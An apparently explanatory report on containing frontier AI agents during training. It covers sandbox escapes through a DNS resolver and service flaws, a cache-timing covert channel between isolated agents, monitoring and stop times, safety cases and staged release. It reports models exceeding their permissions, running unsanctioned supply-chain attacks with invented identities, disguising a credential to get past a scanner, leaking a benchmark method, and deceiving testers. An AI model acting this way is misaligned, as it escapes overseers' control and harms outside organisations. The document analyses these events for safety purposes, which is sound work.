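The table gives the expected number of complete failures in 100,000 runs. The percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones. But they show that a fourth layer adds almost no protection when the first three already share a weakness. Reducing the common causes from 5 per cent to 1 per cent prevents 40 of the 50 failures.

The formula is too optimistic in one way, because it treats each failure as a chance event. Agents look for flaws, and the July agents told each other what they had found, so a layer that fails in 1 per cent of runs this week may fail in most of them next week. Failures can also cluster, because a mistake in a test's configuration affects every run that uses it. A developer may see no failures for years and then hundreds in a few days.

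The testing contractor Irregular made a mistake of this kind. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced its customers' public incidents to the same fault in one test scenario. OpenAI says its models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model attacked the real site without having to get past any barrier.

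Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, or about one in 47,000. This rate may understate how often isolation failed, because it leaves out any runs in which the barrier was missing but the model didn't touch a real system. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

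### The September failure

Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It required stronger sandboxes for anything that runs model-written code, and for software that processes output an agent could use to take it over. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The strictest rules applied to its Astra models and to all cybersecurity work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

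On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet from its offline environment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. The agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, but its search tool returned nothing useful. It tried to reach public search engines and failed, then discovered that the environment's DNS resolver, which looks up the addresses of websites, was passing queries to the internet. The agent used this to question a public chatbot.

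One wrong setting was therefore enough to give the agent internet access, which the August rule was supposed to prevent. OpenAI had said in August only that it had started to implement the new requirements, so the rule may have been sound but not yet fully implemented. The known harm was trivial, but an agent that can send a question to a chatbot can also send out a short description of a secret training method.

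Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI. OpenAI blocked the route in two independent layers, restricted the resolver to approved queries, and decided not to resume training that model.

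The pause, which lasted until 1 October, also stopped a great deal of other work. *OpenAI AI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions via DNS* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that it covered tool-using work with OpenAI's most capable models.

### Attacking the sandbox on purpose

OpenAI then told its own agents to attack isolated copies of its research environment. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the agents included the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber and used hundreds of billions of tokens. OpenAI gave them its code and configuration details, and set them goals such as reaching an outside server or crossing an internal security boundary.

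After July, OpenAI kept some outside connections for collecting measurements, writing logs and checking credentials. The agents "found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services", according to a company statement quoted by Business Standard, and each flaw gave them limited internet access. They also escaped from microVMs by combining several bugs.

These results undermine risk estimates that multiply together each layer's small chance of failure, because that calculation assumes the layers fail independently. The common cause was probably the agents' skill, since they broke quite different kinds of barriers, which a shared supplier or a careless administrator would not explain. A model that can break out of a virtual machine is also more likely than most to find a flaw in a logging service, and the layers become less independent as models improve.

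The agents also found a way to send messages between isolated tasks. Programs on the same processor may share a cache, a small store of very fast memory. One agent changed what was in the cache, and another read the message by measuring how long data took to load. This is the kind of covert channel that Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring to check for models that try to collaborate, which may detect such messages but doesn't prevent them. Giving each isolated agent its own processor would come closer to preventing them but cost more.

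Summing up the exercise in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that the agents had found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and possible to hide from the company's monitors. By OpenAI's own account, the agents did find some routes, but these were hard to use or easy to notice. OpenAI's containment therefore relies on monitoring as well as on barriers.

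OpenAI fixed the flaws and contributed patches to widely used software, including the Linux kernel. Many other developers build their sandboxes from the same components, so they benefit too. But sharing components also means that an unknown flaw in one of them could let models escape from sandboxes at several companies at once.

Even a large exercise can't show that no flaws remain. If *n* independent attempts to escape all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 failed attempts, the chance could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. This limit applies only to attackers like those in the exercise, and a model in training may become more capable than any model OpenAI could have used to test its sandbox. The company acknowledges that future models may find weaknesses that current ones miss. It has reserved computing power for continuous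 test attacks and includes the results in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, explains that these models now train without access to the live internet. According to Engadget, OpenAI will keep this policy until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't said what those safeguards would be. Unless OpenAI states its conditions, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it relaxes the policy because its safeguards have improved or because its competitors are catching up.

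The policy also doesn't completely isolate the model. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing requires outside connections. Engineers can make these connections narrower, but the September exercise showed that many of them had flaws.

Anthropic has adopted similar limits. In August it saw no need to pause as OpenAI had, saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). TechCentral.ie describes the change as an end to live web access in Anthropic's internal evaluations.

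A company can disconnect its models without pausing their training, so these positions are compatible. Still, two competitors that had disagreed about pausing imposed much the same restriction within weeks of each other. Perhaps engineers at both companies concluded that they couldn't yet trust their models online. Political pressure may also have contributed. IANS reports that Anthropic had disclosed unintended actions by Claude against outside organisations, including US government websites, and that the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

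### Shortening the time to a stop

Monitoring can shorten the time until someone stops an agent, but it doesn't contain the agent. OpenAI's system starts with activation classifiers, small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token. If they detect something suspicious, other models review the agent's reasoning and tool use, and more powerful models can review the full record. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble.

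If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the responders needed a reason to stop the test.

OpenAI estimates that running a model with monitoring takes about 20 per cent more computing power than running it without. With a fixed number of chips, monitoring would therefore use about a sixth of the capacity.

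To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, which would have been plenty of time to respond. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, so the replay is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of escape. The replay also doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms. If 1 per cent of 100,000 harmless runs set off an alert, staff would have 1,000 false alarms to rule out, with half an hour for each, and they might start dismissing alerts too quickly.

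An alert also has to lead to a stop. If the 30-minute rule had been in force and worked on 19 July, it would have stopped the agents more than two hours before they read OpenAI's stored passwords and keys. The rule existed on 20 September, but stopping a single agent still took about two and a half hours. OpenAI's detection seems to have improved faster than its ability to respond, so a reliable automatic stop may now be more useful than a quicker alert.

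Monitors can have flaws too. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's July monitoring system that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the problem in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fix.

### What isolation costs

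OpenAI says that its August measures were very costly and delayed its research. Some of this cost is temporary, because engineers have to move each type of work to a new environment only once. The monitoring and the continuous attacks on the sandbox are permanent expenses and will probably grow with the number of agents.

Training on saved pages may also be less realistic. A copy of a shop's website can show its prices but can't take an order unless engineers build a simulation of the shop. OpenAI says training and most evaluations don't need the live internet. But many of its models end up in products such as Dots, which browse and use apps on a customer's behalf. If these models first use the live web during internal deployment, some faults will appear only then, when the models have more permissions and connections.

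An incomplete offline environment could even encourage agents to escape. The agent in September started looking for a way out when its search tool failed, and agents in May started leaving messages when one of them lacked a file. A missing page can make an ordinary task impossible, so developers who cut off the internet need to check that agents can still complete their tasks with what is left.

A model trained offline might also learn that nothing it attacks is real. SC Media writes that the model in Irregular's test mistook a real website for part of the exercise and attacked it. A model trained only on copies of websites might make this mistake more often. This is speculation, but a developer could test it by training two versions of a small model, one offline and one with carefully controlled access to live sites, and comparing how they treat an unfamiliar address.

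The most drastic option is an air gap, the physical separation of a data centre from outside networks. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes two objections from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher interviewed by Fortune. Research teams would have to work at the data centres themselves, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the expense. InfoCom's version limits his argument to a company that does this alone. If every developer did the same, all of them would move more slowly, but none would fall behind the others because of it.

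InfoCom also describes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer's complaint that almost every one of his posts on X attracts five to ten comments telling the company to just disconnect its models. He explains that thousands of researchers build, change and test training environments, and that they need many different tools and resources to do so. He still considers secure sandboxing tractable. The September failure is consistent with his view, because it came from a setting that OpenAI could correct, but it suggests that more such settings will turn up while so many people are changing so many environments.

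Adler's comparison looks different if the company also has to protect its weights from a capable state. RAND already recommends complete isolation as one option at SL5, so the same air gap would help prevent both theft of the weights and escape by AI agents. People would still have to carry data across the gap and check it.

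## What should a model have to pass before it gets wider access?

A developer that tests a model only before public release will miss incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of that attack, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), so no release test would have applied to it. A model can also be stolen before release, and employees may connect it to the company's own code long before customers can use it. A developer therefore has to decide several times whether to widen access to a model, and should settle in advance what evidence would rule that out.

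### Three checkpoints

OpenAI's account of 18 November 2026 describes a safety review between research and internal deployment, and another between internal and external deployment. Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model. If the evidence isn't good enough, the company may stop training or hold back a release.

The developer has to repeat the first check throughout training because the model keeps changing. OpenAI has reason to keep strict controls at this stage because the model hasn't finished its safety training and takes huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews one by one. Researchers may also use much larger setups than customers do. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Monitors flag misaligned behaviour during a training run, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains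 that trends in these flags help the company decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

A decision to pause is only useful if someone can carry it out quickly. In September, staff took about two and a half hours to stop one agent. OpenAI now has a system called Control Room, which cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works on the servers that run the model, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into every program. Output also stops if Control Room fails. But most of the delay in September probably came before the order to stop, and Control Room doesn't shorten that part.

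Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around safety and security limits, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. For example, a model is easier to catch cheating if it states its plan to cheat in its chain of thought. This checkpoint deserves particular care because a model that passes it leaves the sandbox.

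Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more of these tests, attacks its own safeguards with automated tools and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also reviews the alerts from internal use, which can reveal faults that the tests were not designed to find.

### Thresholds in the developers' frameworks

Developers also have rules that depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

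OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High level. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release. It has to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model.

GPT-6 Astra was the first test of this rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 18 August, it wrote that some Astra training met its new security requirements, but many other tasks still had to wait. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at Critical, and the company began releasing it that month. OpenAI therefore seems to have written much of the standard while deciding whether Astra met it. The framework allows this, but a standard is more convincing if the company sets it before it has a particular model to assess.

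The standard for passing is also vague. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use but objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how certain the company must be that the safeguards work. A committee of OpenAI's safety leaders recommends whether to go ahead, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser about timing, since under it risk assessment "may" take place during development.

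Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company reviews a safety case before externally launching a model that reaches one, and it has extended this review to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI similarly requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of models that reach its High level in cybersecurity. A test like the one in July might not count as deployment under either rule. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower levels to catch less extreme risks sooner.

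In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to rely on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is more open about competition than a promise the company might break, but outsiders have no fixed point at which they can expect Anthropic to stop. Anthropic can still choose to slow down. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, and that the company says the decision was independent of any security incident.

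*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds in nine developers' policies, but each company sets its own. Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders proposed common standards that would require a developer to show adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits on perplexity combined with other tests, though OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

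### What to test

Tests for dangerous abilities are meant to find the most a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over its protected research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond a goal. That is close to one of OpenAI's definitions of Critical, which is carrying out new kinds of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal.

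AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't describe the public versions. The simulated network also had no security staff to respond to an attack. But better tools or a bigger budget might have improved the results, so failing to find an ability is weaker evidence than finding one. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either overcome this or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

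Developers also need to test whether a model stays within its assigned task. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI checked whether agents bypassed restrictions, misled users about obstacles, exceeded their permissions or broke the company's rules of conduct. It also checked whether they carried out unauthorised requests from other agents, as hundreds of agents did in July.

Safeguards need their own tests. Testers have to switch them off to see everything the model would attempt, but that doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop it. According to Business Standard, OpenAI described in October testing its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to disable the monitors. Testing safeguards with single questions isn't enough, because a model may refuse at first and give in after several follow-ups. In a 13 November paper, Anthropic recommends simulating the whole conversation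 and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

Finally, engineers have to check the test environment before a run starts. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers, so the network was easier to attack than AISI intended. That fault affected only the result, but a similar one can endanger real systems, as Anthropic's misconfigured tests did. Engineers should try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, and make sure that no fictional target shares its name with a real one and that every task has a solution.

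### Out-of-scope attacks in AISI's tests

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested whether it would attack targets outside its assigned task. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could affect a real system. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in software that the victim will later install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In some runs, it invented identities to deceive the software's developers.

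AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, so these figures describe what the model tried to do and can't be used to predict how often a customer would see it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, so the reply was partly to blame in those runs. But Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

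AISI has also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs with access to the live internet. If no run contained more than one, that is about 16 per cent of runs. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the simulated ones, because they include unsanctioned actions of any kind rather than only completed attacks. But they make it harder to argue that the behaviour happens only in simulations.

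AISI thinks the main limitation of its test is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use, perhaps because of what they thought the test was for. Still, models that scored better in the tests tended to do better in real use. Tests may therefore be more reliable for comparing two models than for predicting how often either will fail.

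### What a clean record proves

A fault as common as Astra's is easy to find. At 29.2 per cent, nine independent runs have a 95 per cent chance of showing it at least once. Rare faults are much harder to exclude, and the 3/*n* rule for failed attacks on a sandbox applies to them too. If *p* is the chance of failure in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this 5 per cent:

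(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is about 0.1 per cent per run. If the developer then runs the model a million times a day, it could still fail about 1,000 times a day.

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper bound per run | Failures a day still possible at a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | 10,000 |
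| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001 per cent | 1 |

The real number may be far lower, but the test can't show that. Better bounds require more runs. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 on Zero Energy, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and three million about $500 million.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 situations with 30 small variations each, and the model nearly always behaves the same way in all 30, the developer has little more than 100 independent observations, and the bound rises to about 3 per cent. Similarly, if the model recognises 90 per cent of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 provide evidence about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the bound rises to 1 per cent.

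OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors to find rarer faults. The agents repeatedly change a task to try to make the model misbehave, and have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This finds more faults per run than repeating the same test, but it can't measure how common the faults are because it targets the worst cases.

### The long-horizon model

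OpenAI had to withdraw one model from internal use after it had passed the company's existing tests. The model was designed to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees saw new kinds of failure during limited internal use. The model often kept looking for a way around the limits of its sandbox, where earlier models usually gave up.

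In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results on a training benchmark only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions were to post them on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, found a flaw in its sandbox after about an hour and published its method for the benchmark. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries, so this small leak of an algorithmic secret could not be undone.

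In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner. Checking single actions was not enough, because each could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it.

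OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason. It failed, so the outcome was minor, but the attempt resembled the behaviour that had led to the pause. Replays are also an easy test in one respect, because the developer already knows which situations the model will face.

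OpenAI restored limited access and wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It discovered the same day that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The July test had no such monitor, so the lesson from one persistent model did not protect OpenAI from another. A developer that finds a new kind of failure at one checkpoint should probably recheck the others for it.

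### A safety case for a training run

Since tests, monitoring and replays all leave gaps, a developer needs some way to judge them together. A safety case does this by stating a claim about one activity, dividing it into smaller claims and giving the evidence for each. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic writes that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages and should ideally end in an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

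Suppose a developer wants to continue reinforcement learning for two more weeks, with thousands of agents and no access to the live internet. Its main claim is that this is acceptably safe. A very short version of its case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward attacks on safeguards | Review of tasks and rewards; trend in monitoring flags | Flags that rise as training continues |
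| Agents cannot reach outside systems | Attacks on the sandbox by the strongest available model; configuration check | Any unauthorised outside contact |
| Monitors would notice an attempt | Replayed incidents, and staged ones new to the monitors' designers | A missed incident |
| Staff could stop the run in time | Unannounced drills, timed from first sign to stop | A drill that exceeds the limit |
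| The model has not outgrown the evidence | Capability tests at fixed intervals | A score above a limit set before the run |

Some of this resembles the claims that Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI, will assess. As thezvi quotes them, the claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

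The developer can then attempt an estimate:

expected serious incidents = runs × chance of an attempt × chance that it escapes × chance that staff stop it too late

In an invented example, an agent does ten million runs, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it attempts to escape in any run, a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 1 in 100 chance that staff then respond too slowly. Multiplying these gives 0.1 expected serious incidents, or nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one. About 3,000 test runs without an attempt could support the first chance. The other two are harder to measure because an agent skilled enough to escape may also be better at avoiding the monitor.

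The last column of the table is useful even without reliable figures. If OpenAI had written such a case for its tests in June, the secret message board that staff found on 27 June would have contradicted it. OpenAI would then not have been allowed to continue the tests until someone fixed the argument.

A safety case can also give false confidence, since the people who write it usually want the activity to go ahead. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and missed the dangers that destroyed it. An AI developer could reduce this risk by paying a separate team to argue that the run should stop.

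OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. By November, IT之家 reported that OpenAI was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and accepted that this would slow its releases.

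### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in internal tests. This is the best public evidence so far that a pre-release check can stop a nearly finished product, even when the company has strong commercial reasons to sell it.

The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework would not have caught the problem, because they concern what a model can do, while GPT-6.1 failed for its tendency to deceive and exceed its permissions. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision with the out-of-scope attacks that AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which completed those attacks in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. A rule that a new model must behave no worse than its predecessor would have stopped GPT-6.1, but it would also allow the release of a model with much the same faults as its predecessor.

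OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. A quick replacement may mean that engineers found and corrected the fault, or that they adjusted the model until it passed. If an unsafe version has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, and a company tests five such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 41 per cent. Companies can guard against this by withholding some tests from the engineers who correct the model and publishing how many versions they tried.

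A developer that shelves a release also has to decide whether employees may keep using the model. If GPT-6.1 was too likely to exceed its instructions to be released to customers, OpenAI needed to be at least as cautious about using it internally, where it could have had more access.

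## How does staged release work, and what does it achieve?

A developer can limit the damage from faults that testing missed by releasing a model in stages. If the model has abilities that attackers would want, staged release also gives defenders some time to prepare. Finding faults may take days or weeks, but preparing defences can take months, so a release slow enough to catch faults can still be much too fast for defenders.

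### GPT-2's four steps

OpenAI made staged release well known in AI in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or post abuse automatically. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company published the rest over nine months. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, along with a collection of text from all four versions that researchers could use to build detectors. It published the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

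OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps, giving everyone a larger model each time. Most later staged releases instead give more people access to the same model. Because anyone could download the GPT-2 weights at every step, OpenAI could delay the next version but could not withdraw one it had already released.

Between steps, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical understanding, and less of it by mid-May. It also gave four research institutions early access, under legal agreements or through an interface that let them generate text without having the model's weights. One of them, Cornell University, studied how people respond to generated text and found that larger models brought diminishing returns in fooling readers, which made the next step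 look less risky.

OpenAI concluded that the delay had mainly affected attackers with low or moderate skill. It acknowledged that it could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals well, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented any, because GPT-2 may not have been very dangerous. Many critics at the time accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of keeping academics from checking its claims. Two students at Brown University built a similar model and published it before OpenAI released its largest version, partly to show that this could be done. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy too, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

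OpenAI learned from the replications that withholding a model achieves little once others can build it. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how close others are to doing so, which OpenAI mostly could not find out. It also had to negotiate a separate agreement with each partner, and noted that each additional partner made an early leak more likely.

### From published files to controlled access

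After moving to Hugging Face, Irene Solaiman described six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A system can be fully closed, released in stages, hosted on the developer's website, available through an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests), downloadable, or fully open, with its training data and other components also public. More open systems are easier for outsiders to study and audit, but harder for the developer to control.

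Staged release is perhaps better understood as a way of moving through the other levels of release, though Solaiman treats it as one of the six. In 2022 Stability AI hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release began. Solaiman thinks serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so the leak left little time to learn from the first stage.

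In *Structured access* (2022), the researcher Toby Shevlane argues that developers should let people interact with a model without handing it over, so that they can widen access and keep control. The developer restricts what users may do and prevents them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers makes both easier. The developer can then change the restrictions for all users at once or cut off a single user, which it can't do once users have their own copies.

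Most of the important staged releases of 2026 used some form of structured access. Solaiman warned that the developer still doesn't see everything, because approved users can share their passwords or screens. The Discord group got into Claude Mythos Preview in roughly this way, through a contractor's access.

### Who gets in, what they can do, and when it stops

The developer first decides who gets access. It may choose organisations that have the most to protect, people whose identity it has checked, or a random sample of its customers. It then limits what these users can do with the model. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected its first partners to use Mythos Preview for tasks such as searching their own software for flaws and simulating attacks on their own systems.

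For a public product, the developer usually has to enforce such limits automatically. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that check requests and answers for dangerous cybersecurity work. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. As a result, a trick that gets slightly past the classifiers tends to reach only harmless tasks, but honest users lose some of the model's help.

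The developer also needs records, because when it discovers a trick, it may have to find out who else used it. Anthropic therefore began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. It acknowledged that this was a drawback, since many businesses don't want a supplier to keep their data.

Finally, the developer needs to decide when to widen access, wait or return to the previous version, which is called a rollback. It might widen access after a set number of sessions without a serious failure, wait if a fault is still unexplained, and roll back if failures exceed a limit. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made it flatter its users and encourage self-harm. Evaluators outside the company identified the problem after release, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

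A rollback is quick if the old version is still running, because engineers only have to send requests back to it. But a rollback can't undo what the new version has already done. An agent may have sent emails, changed code or moved money, so its developer needs a record of its actions as well as a copy of the old model.

Software companies have long used staged release. In a canary release, engineers send perhaps 1 per cent of users to a new version of a program and leave the rest on the old one. They compare crashes, delays and complaints in the two groups, and automatically return everyone to the old version if the new one does worse. CrowdStrike's faulty file did so much damage in July 2024 partly because the company sent such files to all its customers at once. It later began sending them in stages.

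A crash is easy to count, but a wrong answer from an AI model can look much like a right one. A canary release of a model therefore also needs people or programs that can recognise a failure.

### A worked example

Imagine that a model has a defect that causes a serious failure in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. The developer starts with a pilot of 1,000 sessions a day and continues for 14 days. In 14,000 sessions, it should expect 1.4 failures. The chance of seeing at least one is

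1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^14,000 ≈ 75 per cent

If the developer had released the model to everyone immediately and people had used it for 10 million sessions a day, the defect would have caused about 1,000 failures on the first day.

The pilot still has a one-in-four chance of missing the defect, so a middle stage is useful. At 100,000 sessions a day, the defect would cause about ten failures on the first day, which should be enough for someone to notice. The table also includes a second defect that is a hundred times rarer.

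| Stage | Sessions | Defect in 1 of 10,000 sessions | Defect in 1 of a million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 1,000 a day for 14 days | 14,000 | 1.4 failures expected, 75 per cent chance of at least one | 0.014 expected, 1.4 per cent chance |
| Middle stage, 100,000 a day for 7 days | 700,000 | 70 expected, near certainty | 0.7 expected, 50 per cent chance |
| Full release, first day | 10 million | 1,000 expected, near certainty | 10 expected, near certainty |

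The rarer defect has about an even chance of going undetected in both early stages. A developer could lengthen the middle stage, but each extra week delays the benefits to everyone else and gives competitors time to catch up.

A clean pilot is also weaker evidence than it looks. By the 3/*n* rule, a model that completes 14,000 sessions without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 4,700, or more than 2,000 failures a day at full release. If people recognise only half of the failures they see, the pilot's chance of revealing the defect falls from 75 to about 50 per cent. Some faults appear too late for the pilot to catch. For example, a model might write code with a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year.

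The faults a pilot finds also depend on who takes part. A group of security companies may run thousands of sessions without asking about medicine, so they can't reveal a fault in medical advice. A random sample of customers is better for finding ordinary defects. But a developer that wants to protect important systems has to choose the organisations that run those systems, and will probably need a separate pilot to find the other faults.

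### Claude Mythos Preview

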